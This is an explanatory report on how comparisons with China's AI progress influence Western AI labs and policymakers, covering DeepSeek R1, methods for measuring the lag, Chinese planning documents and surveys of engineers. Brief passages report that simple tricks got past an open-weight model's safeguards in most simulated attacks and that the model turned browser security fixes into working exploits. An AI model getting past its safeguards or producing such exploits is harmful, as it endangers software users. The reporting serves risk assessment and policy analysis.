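# How comparisons with China affect the choices of Western AI engineers and policymakers

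## What the comparison with China claims and how it could change decisions

Most of the companies that build leading AI models are in the United States and China, and Western engineers, executives and officials often compare the two countries' progress. The comparison usually comes with advice to build faster, release sooner, regulate less, or sell China fewer chips. Its strongest form is the race narrative, the claim that the two countries are racing to build the most powerful AI and that whoever gets there first will gain lasting dominance. Some researchers and officials think the competition is real and justifies speed. Others think Western companies and politicians exaggerate it, and that people who believe the exaggeration make worse decisions about safety and law.

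The best-known episode began on January 20, 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, a method that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had brought to market with its o1 model about four months earlier. DeepSeek (2025) rated R1 "on par with OpenAI-o1" and gave it away under a license that lets anyone build products on it. R1's apparent cost drew as much attention as its quality. A month before, DeepSeek (2024) had put the training cost of V3, the model R1 was built on, at $5.576 million. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and on January 27 the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Liu and Widder (2026) write in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that investors feared efficient models would need fewer chips.

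Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite of 1957, as the Washington think tank FDD reported in *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025). Chuck Schumer, leader of the Senate's Democrats, repeated the phrase on the Senate floor on January 27, in the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and again in a longer speech, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. In the longer speech, he said "China is catching up with the U.S. on AI" and warned that worse would follow if China won the contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. "We cannot, we must not allow that to happen," he said, and asked for legislation and investment. President Trump called R1 a "wakeup call for our industries," as Steidler quotes him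 in *China’s DeepSeek AI Coup*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, praised the model and promised "we will pull up some releases," according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

People demanded other things besides speed. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted calls from lawmakers and companies for tighter limits on chip sales and clearer federal AI standards. It also thought R1 raised doubts about Trump's initial hands-off approach to AI policy.

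### Terms and dates

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mostly sell access to their best models and keep the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a model produces, on their own computers. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that R1 is not fully open source, because DeepSeek did not release the training data.

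Export controls are US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had built to reduced specifications so it could sell them in China under the first version of those rules.

A safety framework is a set of rules a lab publishes for itself on what tests and protections a model needs before the lab trains it further or releases it. Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. This testing requires staff and takes weeks, so a lab in a hurry could cut it to save time.

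The main dates are these:

- 2017: China's government publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan.
- 2022: The United States introduces export controls on advanced AI chips.
- October 2023: The United States extends the controls to the H800, and President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety and security.
- January 20, 2025: DeepSeek releases R1. On the same day Trump revokes Biden's order.
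- March 2026: China publishes its 15th Five-Year Plan, which contains a brief reference to AGI.
- July 16, 2026: Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, unveils Kimi K3, an open-weight model with frontier-level results.

### Four claims

Schumer's longer speech runs to a few hundred words and passes from DeepSeek's chatbot to the fate of the country without a pause. On the way it combines four claims, which people who make the comparison seldom separate:

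- Closeness: Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones.
- Speed: Chinese labs improve faster than American ones, so the gap is shrinking.
- Intent: China is trying to reach AGI first.
- Urgency: the West must therefore hurry.

A lab can be close behind the leaders without gaining on them, as when it is eight months behind one January and still eight months behind the next. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument about DeepSeek in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He granted that DeepSeek's V3 came near the best American models on some important tasks, but estimated that the cost of training a model of any given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much by January 2025. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, which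 he estimated should halve the cost again, so training it for about an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been ordinary progress. On those figures DeepSeek was on the trend line at best, and what was new was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in cost.

R1 had a different explanation. Training models to reason was so new that every lab had spent little on it, and small sums still bought large gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could briefly match each other, and he expected it to pass as spending rose. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter chip controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also cites later analysis that found a naive extrapolation from past trends would have predicted R1's performance.

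Fast progress in AI is weak evidence that a company or government is trying to build AGI. A company can improve quickly because it wants to sell cheap software, and a government can encourage it because it wants more productive factories. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that this is roughly what is happening. They write that Beijing wants AI adopted across the economy, that most of its influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies." The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the opposite view, treating frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as two halves of one policy. Both sides can cite the Five-Year Plan. As translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, it includes an instruction to officials to "explore development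 paths for general artificial intelligence," but this takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. Talking about what "China" wants adds to the confusion, because the founder of a lab may want AGI badly while the ministry that regulates the lab wants something else.

Even if China does intend to reach AGI first, the case for urgency needs a separate argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, model the choice as a payoff matrix for two players who each either race or hold back. On their estimate of the payoffs, racing makes sense only against an opponent who is also racing, and even then a country that holds back has other ways to stop its opponent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of racing: the rival may win anyway, the race may lead to war, and people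 may lose control of the AI it produces. The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what use a lead of a year or two would be to a country that then let its rival catch up.

There are also serious arguments for speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead gives a country "room to maneuver," because it can give up part of that lead to make the technology safe. His argument assumes that the leader will use its lead this way, which Rendall and colleagues doubt of the current US administration. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Amodei feared that a China with equal AI would put more of it to military use and take "a commanding lead on the global stage."

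People who accept every step of the argument up to urgency can still disagree about what to do next. Amodei mainly proposed keeping chips out of China, which slows China down. Schumer asked Congress for a more robust effort after R1. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*, he later attacked Trump's approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip on the same ground, saying it would help China win.

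### From the gap to a decision

A Chinese model has no effect on a safety test in San Francisco until somebody there forms a view of it. The path runs in four steps:

actual gap → perceived gap → belief about the rival's intent → choice

The actual gap is a lag, the number of months since the leading model reached the level of the follower's best current model. The perceived gap is what a person believes the lag to be, which can differ from the actual gap even when the person is well informed. Days after R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said the United States led by three to six months, according to the Starkville Daily News' *There is a 'wake-up call' for US to be the leader*. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older." Both could have reasoned carefully, since Sacks compared R1 with o1 and counted from o1's release,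 while Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained long before.

The cost figure lost more of its context as it was repeated. DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and warned in its report that the sum left out all earlier research and trial runs. The figure also covered only V3, not the extra training that produced R1. In Washington, The Hill left out the warning and wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have "spent just $5.6 million" and used a couple of thousand chips "to train its latest models." Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that the company owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. If so, its total spending was not vastly different from an American lab's. Companies that gain from public alarm also help shape how large the gap seems. Transformer's *How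 Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this history through newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings.

People's conclusions about the rival depend a good deal on their country and role. Liu and Widder compared official texts and online discussion in both countries in the months after DeepSeek released R1. US officials saw DeepSeek's Nvidia chips as evidence that chips were getting past export controls, while China's state news agency saw them as evidence that the controls had failed. Users of the American forum Reddit talked about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu said that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

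The last step can also feed back into the earlier ones. Liu and Widder argue that claims about a race help to justify spending and restrictions, which people later cite as proof of the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar loop between governments, in which a country that races gives its opponent a reason to start racing. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither account includes a measure of how strong the effect is.

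The choice at the end of the path may be as small as an engineer deciding whether to run one more test before a deadline. It may also be a company setting a release date or rewriting its safety framework, or a government dropping a bill or banning a chip. Some of these choices skip the middle of the path. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reported that Moonshot offered Kimi K3 at well below the price of the models it challenged. That gave an American lab a commercial reason to respond whatever it thought of Beijing's intentions, and the lab would have had the same reason if Moonshot were not Chinese.

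### Acceleration and distortion

This report distinguishes two effects of the comparison with China. Acceleration means making a decision sooner or doing work faster because of the comparison. Distortion means making a worse decision because the comparison was inaccurate, irrelevant to the decision, or given too much weight. Either can occur without the other. A government that funds its cyber defenses a year early because it learns of a capable rival has accelerated a decision, probably wisely. A government that bans the wrong chip because of a misread cost figure has distorted its policy without acting any sooner.

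Three questions help to identify distortion:

1. Is the belief about China accurate?
2. Does it bear on the decision?
3. Would correcting it change the decision?

These questions can be applied to what Sacks said about R1. In a statement that Quartz printed, he said the model showed that the AI race would be "very competitive" and that Trump was right to rescind Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." The belief about competition was accurate, since R1 was a strong model. It is doubtful that this belief bears on the order, because the quality of a Chinese model doesn't show whether an American rule had slowed any American lab. On the third question, the White House had revoked the order on January 20, a week before the alarm over R1, fulfilling a campaign promise, according to the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI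 Policy to Beat China*. Sacks was using R1 to defend a past decision, which a better estimate of the model could not have changed. A more general worry about China may have influenced the promise itself, but R1 is not evidence of that.

Altman's reply to R1 is a different case. He had an accurate view of a competing product, which is plainly relevant to when OpenAI should launch its own. If OpenAI did bring releases forward, that was acceleration, though perhaps not much, since he wrote in the same post that the company would "mostly" continue with its research roadmap, as Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reported. It would also be distortion if OpenAI gave the rivalry too much weight and, for example, cut short tests that mattered more than a few weeks of sales. Finding out whether that happened would require release dates and testing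 records, not just a promise on social media.

Underestimating Chinese progress can do as much harm as overestimating it, though *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate it. After the release of Kimi K3, analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) said the model narrowed the American lead and showed the limits of chip controls. An official who had counted on those controls to keep China years behind would have had little reason to prepare for capable Chinese models that anyone can download.

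## Benchmarks and planning documents: how far behind Chinese AI is and what it is aimed at

Between October and December 2026, officials could find at least three published estimates of how far China trailed the United States in AI: about three months, six to seven months, and six to nine months. The estimates differ mostly because they are based on different models and different tests.

### Calculating the lag

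The usual method looks backward. Take the follower's best current model and its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Then find the first day on which any of the leader's models had that score or a higher one:

lag = today − the day the leader first reached the follower's current score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so Kimi was 93 days behind.

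How far behind Chinese AI appears depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the company had been selling access to the model since October 23, and counting from that date gives 52 days. Even if the follower's current model gets no worse, the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. It then drops all at once, so articles written in the week of a Chinese release tend to report the smallest gaps.

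Some publications report the gap in test scores rather than in months. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. A score gap can't be converted into months, because it shrinks as both models approach the top of a test, whether or not the weaker one is catching up.

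On a scale with no maximum score, a gap in points can be converted into months, but only roughly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of eight points equals about seven months of progress. But Epoch AI found that in early 2026 open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of eight points and only four months. Both figures can be right if the best models had just improved faster than their long-run trend, gaining about eight points in about four months.

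The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025, a score of 145, with a margin of error from 140 to 153. That 13-point range equals most of a year of progress at the frontier.

### Speed and the number of releases

The lag measures the follower's level. Its speed shows only in how the lag changes. Suppose a follower is nine months behind one January and three months behind the next. It began the year where the leader had been nine months earlier, and it ended the year where the leader had been in October. It has covered 18 months of frontier progress in 12, a rate of 1.5. In general:

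rate = 1 + (lag at the start − lag at the end) ÷ time elapsed

If the lag is constant, the rate is 1, which means the follower is progressing as fast as the leader. The example is invented, and the real lag has varied less. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reported that the gap had not changed much.

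The formula gives implausible results over short periods. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 at 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind a month later. The two use different indexes, but together they would mean that DeepSeek made more than six months of progress in one. The jump came from reasoning, where, as Amodei had pointed out, spending small sums still produced large gains. R1 came out 130 days after September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from Meta, hadn't frightened Washington as R1 did, although by the same measure it was only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024.

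Readers of technology news can also mistake frequent Chinese releases for rapid progress. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba released two strong models, and Moonshot and DeepSeek released one each. All four scored between 144.6 and 145.3 on Epoch AI's index, and the last was no better than the first. Over the same months, the best American score rose from 150 in August to 154 in November. OpenAI's o3 had passed the Chinese models' level in April 2025, so the lag grew from a little over three months in July to more than seven by December.

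### The 2026 estimates

The estimates below date from May to December 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and industry, gave a range for the gap between leading American and Chinese labs in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on Chinese models. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai.

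| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best open-weight model against public closed models, general tests | 93 days |
| Freedom Frequency (Wang) | November 2026 | Leading Chinese labs against leading American labs | 6–9 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models, all fields | about 6 months |
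| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, all fields | about 8 months |

Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, while Wang compared China with the United States. In 2026 the two comparisons are nearly the same, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. But Chinese companies also sell closed models, which Raschka's method excludes, so the lag for China as a whole could be shorter than 93 days. Wang gives his range as a general judgment, without a calculation, and it's close to Epoch AI's long-run average.

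The size of the gap also depends on which abilities are compared. In July 2026, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Chow (2026) wrote in the *South China Morning Post* article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks." The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, whose own new model was part of the story. Raschka's figure for the gap at K3's open-weight release is 95 days. British and American government testers looked only at hacking and found a wider gap. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models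 did so about 20 times.

Chinese models aren't always weaker at hacking than at other things. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability to that of an American model from December 2025, but its hacking ability to that of one from February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in this field, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In May 2026, Amodei gave a longer estimate, putting China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

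### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, shows how much one model's lag can move with the test. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, it matched American models about two months old. The tracker mentioned above, which relies on Artificial Analysis' scores, has it 2.2 months behind. CAISI got eight months. Some of CAISI's results make the reason fairly clear:

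| Benchmark | Public questions? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |

All three models score about 96% on the mathematics test, so it no longer shows differences between them, and an average that includes many such tests will make any trailing model look close to the leader. The large differences are on tests whose questions the developers could not easily have seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

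There are two plausible explanations, and the scores aren't enough to tell which is right. Chinese labs may tune their models to well-known tests, or even train on the questions by accident. Or the private tests may happen to involve tasks these models are bad at, such as long stretches of independent programming. A reader might also suspect CAISI's choice of tests, since CAISI is an American agency and DeepSeek a Chinese competitor. But CAISI committed to the tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

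To combine the tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50% when ability and difficulty match and approaches 100% as ability rises. CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each of five fields. DeepSeek V4 comes out at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, that difference predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93% of the time. Hard tasks do most of the work in such a comparison, because every strong model solves the easy ones.

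All of these figures leave out models that labs keep to themselves. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Alibaba's July 2025 model was three months behind o3 counting from the release and seven counting from the announcement, though the version OpenAI released was not quite the one it had first shown. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that defend computer systems (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Raschka's method doesn't count a model like that. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on sale and published its weights within two weeks, which suggests shorter delays. The gap between the best models that exist is therefore probably wider than the gap between public ones, but nobody outside the labs can measure by how much.

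Researchers disagree on the trend. The tracker shows the lag falling from nearly ten months at the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half in mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest lag in January 2025, around the release of R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes cycles in which closed labs pull ahead with a new method and open ones then imitate it, with different benchmarks in each period. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow in July. A claim that China is "six months behind" is about as precise as the evidence allows, and a claim that it is catching up needs a named test and a starting date.

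### Why following is easier than leading

In the invented example, the follower closed half a month of the gap every month. At that rate, it would catch up six months later and then pull ahead. This assumes that making a new advance is as easy as repeating one that someone else has already made.

A lab that is behind knows which methods work. It can read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff, and skip many of the experiments that failed. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited information. Several labs also copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with a fraction of the computing power.

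A lab that is behind can also send a leading model a great many questions and train its own model on the replies, which engineers usually call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of doing this with Claude. Distillation takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distill R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation is equivalent to having several times more computing power.

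Copying requires a leader with a finished model, and the leader can stop it by restricting access to its best models. Even with access, the copy takes perhaps three months to train, during which the leader advances further. Distillation also passes on some skills better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a much smaller model, the smaller model scored 93% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but only 49% on hard science questions, against R1's 72%. If distilled models do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work, that would help to explain why China looks closer on public benchmarks.

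To lead, a lab has to find new methods, and that mostly takes experiments, which use a lot of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Wang puts the American advantage in computing capacity at about seven to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Wang thinks China's own chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Even Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening."

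Chinese labs have also invented techniques of their own. DeepSeek devised a way for models to use less memory and a method of training them by trial and error that needs less computing power. Epoch AI credits both as good research. Labs with few chips have a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save computing power, and one of them could produce another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs are unlikely to catch up entirely in the next two or three years, but doesn't rule it out. Better access to chips would change that forecast. So far, Chinese labs have repeatedly matched what American labs had already achieved, and no Chinese model has led on general ability for long.

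### What China's plans aim at

The lag does not show what China is trying to achieve with AI. The Chinese government has published three main documents on AI, and their aims differ.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Americans who believe in a race often cite the 2030 date. But the plan's headline targets concern science and the size of the industry, including a goal of one trillion yuan a year for the core AI business, and none of them is AGI. The plan also didn't put China in front. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, notes that when ChatGPT appeared five years later, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening at home.

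In August 2025 China's State Council issued the AI+ Initiative, a program to get AI into factories, laboratories, hospitals, shops and government offices. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The document was the government's main AI policy of the year, and it does not mention AGI. This suggests that the government did not think AGI was both near and decisive, though it may have wanted to keep the goal quiet.

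The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), in a half-sentence about exploring "development paths." This is a weaker instruction than the percentage targets in the AI+ Initiative. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean either AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can both translate and write code. Translators have to choose one meaning, so people reading the plan in English don't see the ambiguity.

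Company founders are much less cautious than officials. Liang Wenfeng, who started DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, has said in interviews that the goal is AGI and that the main obstacle is chips rather than money. Zhipu also says its goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective and promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That September, Wu called AGI only a beginning and described a path to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

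The AI Index counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but this popular 23-to-one comparison doesn't measure how hard China is trying. Alibaba's promised spending alone averages nearly $18 billion a year, so the Chinese total evidently leaves out what big companies spend on their own data centers. American companies also spend heavily on theirs, and the United States is certainly far ahead.

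### The dispute over the race to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, has called the race to AGI a dangerous fiction. He argues that the Chinese state is mainly interested in wide adoption of AI and is not rushing to build superintelligence to dominate the world. He doesn't deny that Chinese companies compete with American ones or that some of their founders want AGI. He attributes the story of a race mainly to American companies, investors and politicians, some of whom gain money or lighter regulation from it, and he shares the worry that such talk could start a real race.

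The planning documents largely support him, at least up to 2025, and so does Beijing's chip policy. Wang writes that Chinese labs face prohibitions from Beijing as well as Washington, because Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. If Chinese officials expected AGI soon, and expected the first country to reach it to gain lasting dominance, they would presumably let their labs buy the best chips available. They also require companies to register public chatbots before launch, which would be an odd choice if they thought they were in a race to AGI.

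However, a government that expects AGI in 15 years rather than three could sensibly accept worse chips now in return for independence later. It would still be racing, but over a longer period than Silicon Valley has in mind. The dispute about China's intent is therefore partly about when its leaders think AGI will arrive, and public documents contain very little on that.

The evidence has also changed since Ó hÉigeartaigh first made the argument. The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, which the AI+ Initiative had not done seven months earlier. Epoch AI reads the plan as one of several signs that "the winds are shifting" toward a real push. Wang reports that some Chinese researchers believe combining AI with robots will lead to general intelligence sooner than building better chatbots will. That is a reason to take seriously the Jamestown Foundation's view that adoption and frontier research belong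 together. If the researchers are right, a program to put AI into factories could also be a program for AGI, and the distinction between adopting AI and pursuing AGI would matter less than it seems to.

Still, half a sentence in a plan and a speech by the head of Alibaba are weak evidence of a national effort to build AGI first. A serious state program would need an enormous number of chips, and China has about a tenth of the world's supply, divided among many competing companies. A secret program is possible, but it would have to use chips from the same small supply. As of late 2026, it appears that several Chinese companies want AGI and that the government has become more interested in it, but nobody has shown that Beijing is organizing the country to get there first.

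Some analysts think Beijing's intent matters less than what Chinese models can do. *Red Lines (2026)*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls these a "serious and growing threat" to US national security. Beijing's intent matters little if a criminal anywhere can download the model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an independent result that is just as worrying. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of it, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

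This is the strongest reason to follow Chinese progress closely, and it doesn't depend on any theory about AGI. It also gives a lead of a few months some practical value. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview while no comparable model was openly available, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. However, an American lab that reached AGI a year sooner could not take back GLM-5.3's weights, and a lead helps defenders only if they use it to fix vulnerabilities before the follower catches up.

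## Surveys and online discussion: what Western engineers think about Chinese AI

China's lag in AI affects safety work only through what people believe about the lag. The evidence on what Western engineers think comes mainly from a few surveys, some interviews, a petition and a lot of online discussion. Three of the surveys are too old to show current opinion.

### Surveys from 2019 to 2021

Researchers carried out all three surveys before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so respondents had no Chinese chatbots to compare with American ones. Their answers are more about China as a country or a military power than about the quality of its AI.

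*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports the earliest survey. In September and October 2019 they wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied. Each respondent was given five problems, chosen at random from 13, and rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage them carefully, from 0 (not important at all) to 3 (very important). Most problems averaged about 2.5. Reducing the risks of US-China competition over AI came last by a wide margin, at 1.77. The American public had rated it 2.52 in a survey the year before.

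The researchers surveyed in 2019 generally did not see US-China competition as a pressing problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could reduce them by careful management. Yet they had little trust in Chinese tech firms, national militaries or Facebook to develop AI in the public interest, and much more in scientific associations and international organizations. They also wanted more attention to safety: 68% said the field should give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016, though the two surveys defined safety differently.

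In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against an AI project for the US Department of Defense, and journalists wrote of a rift between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on whether AI professionals would work on such projects. CSET emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020, and 160 answered at least some of the questions. Of these, 38% felt positive about defense work, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

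When Aiken and colleagues asked 75 Western AI engineers which organizations they trusted to develop AI in the public interest, the Chinese government came last, and most respondents did not trust it at all. In a separate question, respondents picked from a list what would make them more willing to do defense work. Of the 53 who already felt positive about such work, 40% (about 21 people) picked a greater threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 9% (three people) of the 33 who felt negative. Foreign threats seem to have motivated mainly people who already liked the work. The option didn't name China, though in 2020 many respondents would have thought of it.

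The largest of the three is *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND, an American research institute. It surveyed 1,178 people between December 2020 and April 2021: software engineers in Silicon Valley, engineers at defense contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments. More than 75% of each group saw Russia and China as serious threats to the United States, according to Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors. Two Pentagon offices paid for the study, according to its data plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*. Russia had no AI industry to rival America's, so concern about both countries probably has more to do with armies and hackers than with AI labs.

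| Survey | Date | Respondents | Replies | Result on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524 (17%) | US-China competition was the least important of 13 problems |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | AI professionals at US companies | 160 (4%) | The Chinese government came last for trust |
| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | Engineers and computer science graduates | 1,178 (1.1%) | Over 75% of each group saw Russia and China as serious threats |

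CSET later gave different figures for its survey, reporting 164 responses in 2019 and a response rate of 1.4%. The table uses the figures from the original report, which describes each round of emails. CSET held focus groups for the project in late 2019, which may explain the earlier date.

### What a 1% response rate allows

RAND's response rate implies that it contacted about 107,000 people, of whom 1,178, or roughly one in 90, replied. The usual margin of error for that many replies is about three percentage points, which accounts for chance in random sampling but not for the possibility that people who answer such surveys think differently from those who don't.

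A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share p of all engineers see China as a serious threat, and that these engineers are r times as likely as the others to reply. Then:

share among respondents = rp ÷ (rp + 1 − p)

If both groups are equally likely to reply, r is 1 and the survey gives the true share. If r is 2, a true share of 60% produces a survey result of 75%. If r is 3, a true share of 50% produces the same result. Nobody knows r for RAND's survey, but people who worry about China may well be more willing to answer questions about national defense.

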